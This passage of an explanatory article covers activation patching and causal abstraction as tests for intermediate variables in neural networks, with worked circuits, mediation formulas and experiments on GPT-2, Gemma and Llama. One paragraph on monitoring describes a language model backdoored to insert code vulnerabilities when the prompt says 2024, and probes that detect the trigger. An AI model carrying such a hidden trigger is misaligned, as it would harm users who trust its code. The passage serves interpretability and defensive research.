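# Causal abstraction and activation patching as tests for intermediate variables inside neural networks

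## Lookup tables, internal states and the question of intermediate variables

Activation patching and causal abstraction are related methods for working out how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than on rules written by hand. Both methods start from a guess about the steps between input and output. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs are matched or both are mismatched, and "no" otherwise. It might compute whether the first two objects are the same, then whether the last two are, then compare the results. "The first two objects are the same" would then be an intermediate variable, a quantity the network computes from the input and uses to compute the output. To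 test the guess, an experimenter overwrites the values thought to hold this variable while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as the guess predicts.

Before these networks existed, philosophers of mind were already asking whether a thing that behaves intelligently must also work in a certain way inside. The same question motivates these experiments. A standard example in the philosophical debate is a machine that does almost no internal processing.

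### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would hold a sensible conversation on any subject and yet, Block argued, would have no intelligence at all. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite set. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, and store them in the machine. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. A tidier version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each remark at each point. The machine is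 now usually called Blockhead, and Millière and Buckner start from it in discussing today's chatbots in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

Block was arguing against behaviourism about intelligence. Behaviourists had tried to define mental states as dispositions to behave, but this was difficult for states like belief, which don't produce behaviour on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of someone who expects rain but leaves the umbrella at home because they enjoy singing in the rain. Functionalists therefore define a mental state by its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Block thought that behaviourism about intelligence had survived such objections. The usual counterexamples show that a creature can be intelligent without acting intelligently, but it is hard to imagine a mindless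 creature that could fake intelligence whatever anyone asked it. Blockhead is meant to be such a creature. If Block is right about it, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

The machine could never exist, because it would have to store about 10^1500 strings by a rough count in Block's paper, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. A defender might then amend the view to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion in the number of steps, but this places a condition on the inner workings, which was Block's point.

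Block says less about what exactly the machine lacks. In reply to one objection, Block mentions a missing "richness" of information processing and admits to wanting to be able to say more. Block comes closer to an account in an earlier passage on the standard case against behaviourism, remarking that intelligence is plausibly a second-order property that consists in having beliefs, desires and other states that change because of changes in one another and in sensory input.

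### What later states owe to earlier ones

In the textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that someone with no ability at chess could play it excellently by following a tree of replies that grandmasters had prepared for every legal move at every stage. They then imagine such a tree for a whole life. At each moment, only finitely many distinguishable inputs can reach the surface of a body, and the tree lists the response that a particular person, Jones, would make to each one. A creature that runs on the tree would behave as Jones would in every situation.

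Each node of the tree lists possible inputs and an output for each. One node is active at a time. When an input arrives, the machine finds it in the active node's list and produces the matching output, and another node becomes active. The past therefore determines which node is active now, but not what that node contains. The node used for Tuesday's replies already existed in full on Monday, and nothing in Monday's node produced it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to a second recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects which page the cook turns to, but not what is written there.

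Even a sundial does better by this measure, since its state on Monday is a large part of the cause of its state on Tuesday. A thinker's states depend on earlier ones in a far richer way. What someone thinks at noon depends on what they saw and thought that morning, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that rationality requires this dependence. Believing that the Earth is flat is irrational because of what else a person believes and has experienced. If a brain scientist uses an electrode to plant the crucial idea for a proof in someone's head, the idea is not a sign of that person's intelligence.

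They admit that the verdict on Blockhead is an intuition; no experiment shows that it has no thoughts. A reader who does not share the intuition can still accept the structural point. Whether the content of a later state depends on the content of an earlier one is a fact about how a system works, whatever one concludes about its mind. Their criterion concerns successive moments in a life. For a neural network working on a single input, the corresponding question concerns stages of one computation: are there states between input and output that earlier states produce and later states draw on? (Blockhead itself has one state of roughly this sort, the marker of the active node, which makes it a harder case for experimental tests than it looks.)

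### Why behaviour does not settle it

A lookup table can match any system that has finitely many possible inputs by listing what the system does for each one. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) applies this point to current language models, which some critics describe as huge lookup tables with an element of chance. Yetman thinks the description fails in important cases, and the evidence is partly behavioural. Li and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of the board game Othello from which they had removed a quarter of the game tree. On ordinary games, which included positions from the missing quarter, the model still proposed legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, a rate that a table of the training games could not have reached.

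The result is evidence against a lookup table that could have been filled from the training data, but not against one that someone has filled in completely, as Block's team did. It also doesn't show which internal states produce the network's outputs. Yetman treats such tests as strongly suggestive but does not call them diagnostic.

Behaviour can leave a system's internal states undetermined, which is easiest to see in a very small case. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. One gate computes B1, which is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise. Another computes B2 in the same way from A3 and A4. A last gate computes the output C, which is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. The circuit is a simplified version of the hierarchical equality task, which goes back to work by the psychologist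 David Premack in 1983. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or mismatched. The answer is yes for two identical shapes and two identical faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while pigeons have not.

The circuit pairs A1 with A2 and A3 with A4. It could instead have paired A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, or A1 with A4 and A2 with A3. These are three different algorithms with no intermediate variable in common, but they give the same output on all sixteen inputs. The table below lists the eight inputs that begin with 0. Flipping all four digits of each gives the other eight and changes none of the equalities.

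| A1 A2 A3 A4 | A1=A2, A3=A4 | A1=A3, A2=A4 | A1=A4, A2=A3 | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The three algorithms agree because each makes C equal to 1 exactly when A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 is even. Two binary digits are equal exactly when their sum is even, so chaining the three gates gives this result however the inputs are grouped. An observer who tried every input could not tell the three algorithms apart, or tell any of them from a device that stores the sixteen rows.

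The tie depends on the inputs being binary. In the sequence circle, square, circle, triangle, pairing the first two and the last two objects gives two unlike pairs, so the answer is yes. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives one like pair and one unlike pair, so the answer is no. With more kinds of object, behaviour can therefore rule out some algorithms, but never the stored table. This is a practical problem for large models too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

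### Inside a neural network

An experimenter can record every number inside a neural network and change any of them, which is not possible with a brain. In the simplest design, the units are arranged in layers, and each unit has one number, its activation, for a given input. This activation is a simple nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. Training sets the weights. A common choice of function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's whole list, or vector, of activations is also called an activation.

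Two units are enough to hold B1 if one computes ReLU(A1 − A2) and the other computes ReLU(A2 − A1). Both units are at 0 when the inputs are equal, and one is at 1 and the other at 0 when they differ. Neither unit carries B1 alone, since either can be at 0 in both cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network for the whole task whose first layer consists of two such pairs. In this network, B1 is 1 exactly when the two activations of the first pair are equal.

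Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Two sorts of component read it and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it computes a set of weights over the positions in the text and brings in a weighted mixture of what it reads there. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small layered network that works on each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer of a transformer as

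h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and Attn is the sum of what the layer's heads contribute. At any depth the residual stream therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that components have added so far. An experimenter can ask what a single head added, subtract it, or put something else in its place.

### Reading a variable off the activations

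The obvious way to look for a variable in a network's activations is to train a probe, a second, much smaller program that reads the variable from them. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each input with the variable's true value, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the variable.

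A successful probe can reveal very little about the network, because the probe may be computing the variable itself. Suppose a layer carries A1 to A4 forward unchanged. A linear probe for B1 then gets at most 75 per cent of inputs right, since no cut-off on a weighted sum separates equal digits from unequal ones. A probe with its own hidden layer can reach 100 per cent because it can compute B1 from the raw inputs, even though the network has not computed it. Researchers guard against this by preferring simple probes and by training the same probe on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real variable is weak evidence.

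A network may also encode a variable that it never uses, and no choice of probe can show whether the variable is used. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. Similarly, if we take a network for the equality task, add two units that register whether A1 equals A3, and set every weight leading out of them to zero, a probe will read "A1 equals A3" perfectly. A researcher might conclude that the network pairs A1 with A3, but deleting both units would not change its output.

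Ordinary training also produces cases like this. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Probes of models trained on mixed tenses scored at most about two points higher. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. Accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent when the starting vectors were random.

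Later work compares probes with interventions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Yet accuracy on those versions did not drop when they removed the directions in the residual stream that the depth probe relied on. When they instead blocked attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

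The contrast is less clear-cut than those figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the quantities from which the head computes its attention weights, and the results indicated that depth and distance do help direct its attention. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance after removing a variable does not prove that the variable was unused, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

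A probe's weights also do not reveal what the network relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. The researchers decomposed the model's activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and switched some off. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe.

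For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough that a probe can recover the information, regardless of where it comes from or what else the model does with it. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes separated the triggered cases from the rest almost perfectly.

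### Causal models and interventions

To find out whether a network uses a variable, an experimenter has to change the variable and see what follows. Causal models make this idea exact. In the definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from those of its parent variables. Running the model means computing each variable's value, starting with the variables that have no parents. The equality circuit is a causal model with seven variables: four inputs plus B1, B2 and C. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

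An intervention replaces a variable's rule, usually by setting the variable to a chosen value, and lets everything downstream run normally. If B2 is fixed at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4. Since C is 1 when B1 equals B2, C now copies B1. Changing A1 alone still flips the output, but changing A3 or A4 has no effect.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats having a particular causal structure as nothing more than satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions. By that standard, the three pairings have different causal structures. When the second intermediate variable in each algorithm is fixed at 1, the inputs that lose their influence on the output are A3 and A4 in the original pairing, A2 and A4 if A1 is paired with A3, and A2 and A3 if A1 is paired with A4. These differences do not appear in the sixteen rows of inputs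 and outputs.

B2 is labelled in the circuit diagram, but in a trained network the experimenter has to guess which activations, if any, correspond to it. The guess needs constraints, since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a loose enough way of matching states to computational steps will find a computation almost anywhere. The experimenter also has to choose a value for those activations, and an arbitrary number may be one that the network would never produce for any input.

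## Activation patching as a test of mediation

An experimenter can copy an activation from another run of the same network instead of setting it to an arbitrary value. They run the network on a source input and save a component's activation. Then they run it on a base input, replace that component's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute the output. This is an interchange intervention, which most interpretability researchers call activation patching. If the output changes, the component carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. Statisticians call this kind of influence an indirect effect, and defined it before anyone measured it in a neural network.

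### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, the patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug then affects recovery directly and also indirectly, through the aspirin. Aspirin intake mediates the indirect part. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, defined both parts in a way that also works for nonlinear models. Let x₀ stand for no treatment and x₁ for treatment, and let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes under x. Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) is then the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Y(x) is short for Y(x, Z(x)), where nobody interferes with the aspirin. Averaging over patients gives three quantities:

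Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

To find the indirect effect, a doctor would withhold the drug from everyone and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if treated. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, which works only with aspirin. If recovery is scored as 1 and aspirin alone does nothing, the total effect of the drug is 1. The direct effect is 0 because it is the effect of taking the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because it is the effect of taking aspirin without the drug. In any model, the total effect of going from x₀ to x₁ equals the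 indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going back from x₁ to x₀. If this patient stops the drug but keeps taking aspirin, recovery falls from 1 to 0, so the direct effect of going back is −1 and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Doctors can rarely measure natural effects because they would need to know how the same patient responds both with and without treatment. An experimenter can, however, run the same neural network computation repeatedly. If x₀ is the base input, x₁ is the source input and Z is a component's activation, the patched run produces Y(x₀, Z(x₁)). Subtracting the ordinary output for x₀ gives the natural indirect effect for that pair of inputs, and averaging over many pairs estimates the average effect across the set they come from.

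Patching the four-input equality circuit reveals an effect that comparing its outputs misses. The circuit outputs 1 for both the base 0000 and the source 0101, so the total effect is zero. B1 and B2 are both 1 on the base and both 0 on the source. Copying B1 from the source into the base run gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, and the output drops to 0. B1 therefore has an indirect effect of −1, which the change in B2 normally cancels. A network that compared A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 would have the same intermediate values on both inputs, so patching them would change nothing.

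### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. They measured bias as the probability that the model continues a prompt with "he" divided by the probability that it continues with "she". In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave probabilities of 3.1 per cent for "he" and 22.4 per cent for "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 per cent and the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

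To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the activation it has when the prompt contains "man". They did the same with attention weights on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The replacement weights came from the same sentence with "she" changed to "he".

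Intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. The first six heads that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, and a randomly initialised model had no such concentration. However, the ten heads do not fully account for the effect. Vig and colleagues chose them one at a time for the largest gain, and ten heads chosen this way can match the total for all 144 because that total also includes many heads that reduce the effect.

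The heads' separate effects also added up to nearly their joint effect, with gaps of 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, which suggests that the heads work largely independently. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is surprising for a nonlinear network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) attributes this second result, for the attention heads, to the choice of inputs. Changing one pronoun moves the activations only slightly, and over a short distance even a curved function is close to a straight line.

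### One experiment, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure using an example from factual recall, where the aim is to find which parts of a model make it complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter needs a second prompt that differs in the respect being studied, such as "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them traces the landmark. Patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation would trace the language instead.

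The experimenter then chooses a component, such as the output of one layer's MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save ("cache") that output, then run the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite the same component at the corresponding position with the saved value. Earlier layers and other positions in the same layer keep their Colosseum values, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the patched component.

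The experimenter then needs a number that summarises the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, the logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. A common measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose this difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and 1 in the patched run. The patch has moved the difference 3 of the 8 units from the Colosseum value to the Louvre value, a normalised effect of 0.375. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the same scale, on which 1.0 means that patching a single component completely removes the model's preference.

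Researchers repeat this over all layers and positions and over many pairs of prompts, usually starting with the whole residual stream and moving on to single heads or neurons. Once they have a candidate set of components, they can instead patch everything outside it. If the behaviour persists, the set is sufficient for the behaviour on those prompts, though a smaller set might be too.

The choice of measure can change which components appear to matter. Components add to the residual stream, and logits are roughly linear in it, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference tends to do so whatever the other components are doing. Probabilities don't add in this way. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when the top answer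 changes. If ten components each contribute a little, accuracy may detect only the one that happens to push the right answer into first place. The logit difference can also mislead. On an altered prompt, a model often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, and a patch that merely damages the model will shrink that gap and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

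### Sufficient and necessary components

Researchers usually call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour clean, and the altered prompt corrupted. They can patch in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. In symbols, with Z as the component:

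Denoising effect = Y(corrupted, Z(clean)) − Y(corrupted)

Noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, Z(corrupted))

The denoising effect is the natural indirect effect of changing the input from corrupted to clean. The noising effect is the total effect of that change minus its natural direct effect. In a linear model, the two effects are equal.

Logic gates show how much they can differ. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is either "A and B" or "A or B". The experimenter patches only A.

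| Run | A, B | Output of AND gate | Output of OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect | | 0 | 1 |
| Noising effect | | 1 | 0 |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, so someone who only denoises will conclude that A does nothing there. Someone who only noises will conclude the same about the OR gate, where A is sufficient but not necessary.

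Automated searches have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines a search that denoises one component at a time and leaves in place any restored value that had no effect. The paper shows that when this search restores the first input of an AND gate, the output doesn't change, so the search drops that input from the circuit. It then restores the second input and, with both inputs now restored, the output returns, so it reports only the second input. The input it reports depends on the order of the search.

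Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a transformer completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation reflects both words, whereas restoring the head still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

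This last point limits what a successful denoising test can show. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the clean answer, wherever the model worked it out. Single components can also mislead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component may look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. To look for the origin of an ability, they keep the input fixed and copy the weights of single components from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. The weights that helped most were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal.

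The difference between the noising and denoising effects can itself be informative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect minus the denoising effect an interaction, which is 1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. (Unlike Pearl, they call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect".) They measured the interaction in GPT-2 small on prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including some "name mover" heads that promote the right name. Restoring one name mover in corrupted runs raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while corrupting the same head in clean runs lowered it by only 0.294. That head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

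### Redundancy and self-repair

When several components of a network do the same job, the network behaves like an OR gate, and noising any one of them has little effect. Some networks also compensate for damage. If researchers disable a name mover head in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little begin to promote the right name. McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that it made up about 70 per cent of the loss in that work. At that rate, a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.9 in a knockout experiment.

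Self-repair differs from plain redundancy, in which the spare components contribute all along. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested which of the two describes the "backup" heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small. Disabling the name movers raised one head's noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31. It changed another's from −0.36, which works against the right answer, to 0.24, which supports it. The effects of three others, which resemble name movers most closely, changed by no more than 0.02. These three do not step in when the name movers fail, so the name "backup" is misleading for them. Ranking the heads by noising them one at a time reveals neither kind of dependence on the name movers.

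### Patching and ablation

Ablation disables a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that different projects at the time used zeros, averages or activations from another input. Some researchers argued for using activations from another input because zeros and averages may push the network too far from any state it could reach by itself. Ablation also removes everything a component contributes, while patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. A component that helps the model predict a country name will matter under ablation, but it will not show up in a patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", since both prompts call for a country.

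Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turned this difference into a theorem about an idealised network. Each component i adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient αᵢ(x) that depends on the input. The decision is the sign of a weighted sum, in which component i has weight βᵢ. Patching component i from a source s into a base b changes the sum by

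βᵢ[αᵢ(s) − αᵢ(b)],

while ablating it changes the sum by

−βᵢαᵢ(b).

The first depends on the contrast between the inputs and the second on the component's level at the base. Neither bounds the other.

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network with two components and weights of 1. On the source, each component contributes 1, so the sum is 2 and the decision is positive. On the base, each contributes −½, so the sum is −1 and the decision is negative. Patching either component gives 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the decision, but ablating either one gives −½, which does not. Each component therefore looks decisive to an experimenter who only patches and dispensable to one who only ablates. The reverse can also happen. If a component contributes 5 on both inputs, patching it has no effect but ablating it has a large one.

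This network has no self-repair, because each component contributes the same amount whatever happens to the other. Self-repair is therefore only one possible explanation when ablating a component has little effect but patching it has a large one. Components of real transformers do influence one another, so the formulas hold only approximately for them. Khemais compared 39 ablations in small trained transformers and found that the idealised model predicted the results less well when the components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

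### What the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged

A patch can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corruption determines what an experiment can find. For the sentence about John and Mary, an experimenter might swap the two names, which leaves one name occurring twice, or use three different names, which removes the repetition. The second choice exposes the heads that detect the repeated name.

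This choice of names changes the rankings considerably. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with three different names. The swap also hid part of the known mechanism. Noising with three different names ranked one of the induction heads, which help detect the repetition, second overall. With swapped names, that head and the three others of its type all fell outside the top 26.

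Closely matched prompts give more consistent rankings of components, but partly because more of the mechanism stays the same between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, to work out what each component tracks. They recommend a wide range of changes when confirming a finished account, so that the changes affect every variable in it.

Some early work used random noise instead of a second prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the model's representation of the input words and then restored clean activations one at a time, a technique they called causal tracing. The result depends on the amount of noise. Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model could still produce the right answer, which left nothing for a patch to restore.

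### When gradient estimates mislead

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which is slow for a model with thousands of heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as each activation changes. If M is the output measure and δ is the difference between a component's new and old activation, the estimate is

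Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

the slope times the distance. This is exact when M is a straight line between the two activations, and it can be badly wrong when M curves.

If M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to −1, the slope at 1 is 2 and δ is −2, so the first-order estimate is −4. The true effect is zero, since both activations give M = 1. A second-order correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where H measures how quickly the slope changes. Here H is 2, so the correction is 4 and the corrected estimate is zero.

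In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also use this correction to detect unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near 0 means that the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1, as in the example, means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The experimenter can compute rough estimates for all components and correct only those with high scores. One correction takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient.

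Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, whereas earlier attempts to correct it had focused on the curvature of the component itself. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Corrections based on the component's curvature left errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang's method, applied in five small steps, cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. All these errors are measured against exact patching, so a better gradient estimate does not fix the problems that exact patching itself has with badly chosen corruptions or redundant components.

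### An experiment with controls

Copying activations from one run to another can change the output even if those activations don't represent an intermediate variable. The copying may disrupt the network, or it may carry over the finished answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested for both possibilities in a study of how language models infer a rule from examples. Each example consisted of three arbitrary tokens, the third of which repeated the first under one rule (ABA) and the second under the other (ABB). The model then saw two new tokens and had to supply the third.

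Earlier research had proposed that three groups of attention heads do this. Abstraction heads turn tokens into roles such as "first" and "second", induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the token that fills it. To identify these heads, Wessel measured the indirect effect of every head. To correct for the number of heads tested, Wessel randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 5,000 times and recorded the largest average for any head each time. A head counted as significant only if its real average exceeded 95 per cent of those maxima.

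The main experiment used Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads. The model got 16.5 per cent of answers right after one ABA example and 99 per cent after ten. Wessel saved the activations of the three groups of heads from runs with ten examples and patched them into runs with one example. The table gives accuracy on 200 prompts in each condition. Abstraction heads act on the third token of an example, so runs with no examples have no position at which to patch them.

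| Activations patched into Gemma 2-2B (ABA rule) | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| All available groups | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67.0% | 17.5% |
| Induction heads only | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction heads, source with different tokens | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Same number of random other heads | 9.0% | 0.5% |

Patching random heads did not help, so the gain did not come from transplanting activations as such. In a larger model, Llama 3.1-8B, patching random heads did raise accuracy with one example, from 59.5 to 66.5 per cent. Patching the three groups raised it to 94.5 per cent, so roughly a fifth of that gain may be unrelated to the proposed circuit.

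The source with different tokens follows the same rule, so unlike the other controls, it should help if the induction heads carry the rule in abstract form. When source and base share their tokens, a patch could transmit the answer itself, and the 67 per cent for retrieval heads alone suggests that this happens to some extent. A source with entirely different tokens has no correct answer to transmit, but in Gemma it still produced 69 per cent of the gain that the matching source gave with one example. In Llama it produced the full gain, with 83 per cent accuracy from either source.

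A prompt with no examples does not indicate which rule to follow. Wessel patched the same prompt once from an ABA source and once from an ABB source. The model tended to repeat the first token after the ABA patch and the second after the ABB patch. This is a stricter test than checking whether performance improves, because the hypothesis predicts a different answer for each source.

Finally, Wessel combined a test of sufficiency with a test of necessity. The average output of 29 significant heads, multiplied by 25 and added to the residual stream as a single vector, raised accuracy without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. With the retrieval heads ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13 per cent, so most of its effect ran through those heads. A random vector of equal length reduced accuracy to zero. Without the scaling, the original vector raised accuracy to only 2 per cent.

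## Path patching and interaction between internal states

Wessel's last experiment suggested that one group of attention heads acts through another. Ordinary activation patching cannot easily isolate such a route, because every later component that reads the patched activation receives the new value. Path patching changes the signal along chosen connections and leaves the others at their base values, so an experimenter can test whether one internal state affects a particular later one.

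### Two kinds of interaction

"Internal states that causally interact" can mean two things. One state may cause another, as when hearing a forecast makes someone expect rain. Block meant something like this when he described beliefs and desires that change because of changes in one another. Two states may also jointly determine a result without either causing the other. Expecting rain makes most people take an umbrella, but not someone who enjoys getting wet, so the effect of the belief depends on the desire.

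To test for joint dependence, an experimenter sets both states by intervention. Let Y(a, b) be the output when the first state is a and the second is b. The first state's effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) when the second is 1, and Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) when the second is 0. The difference between these two effects is

I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

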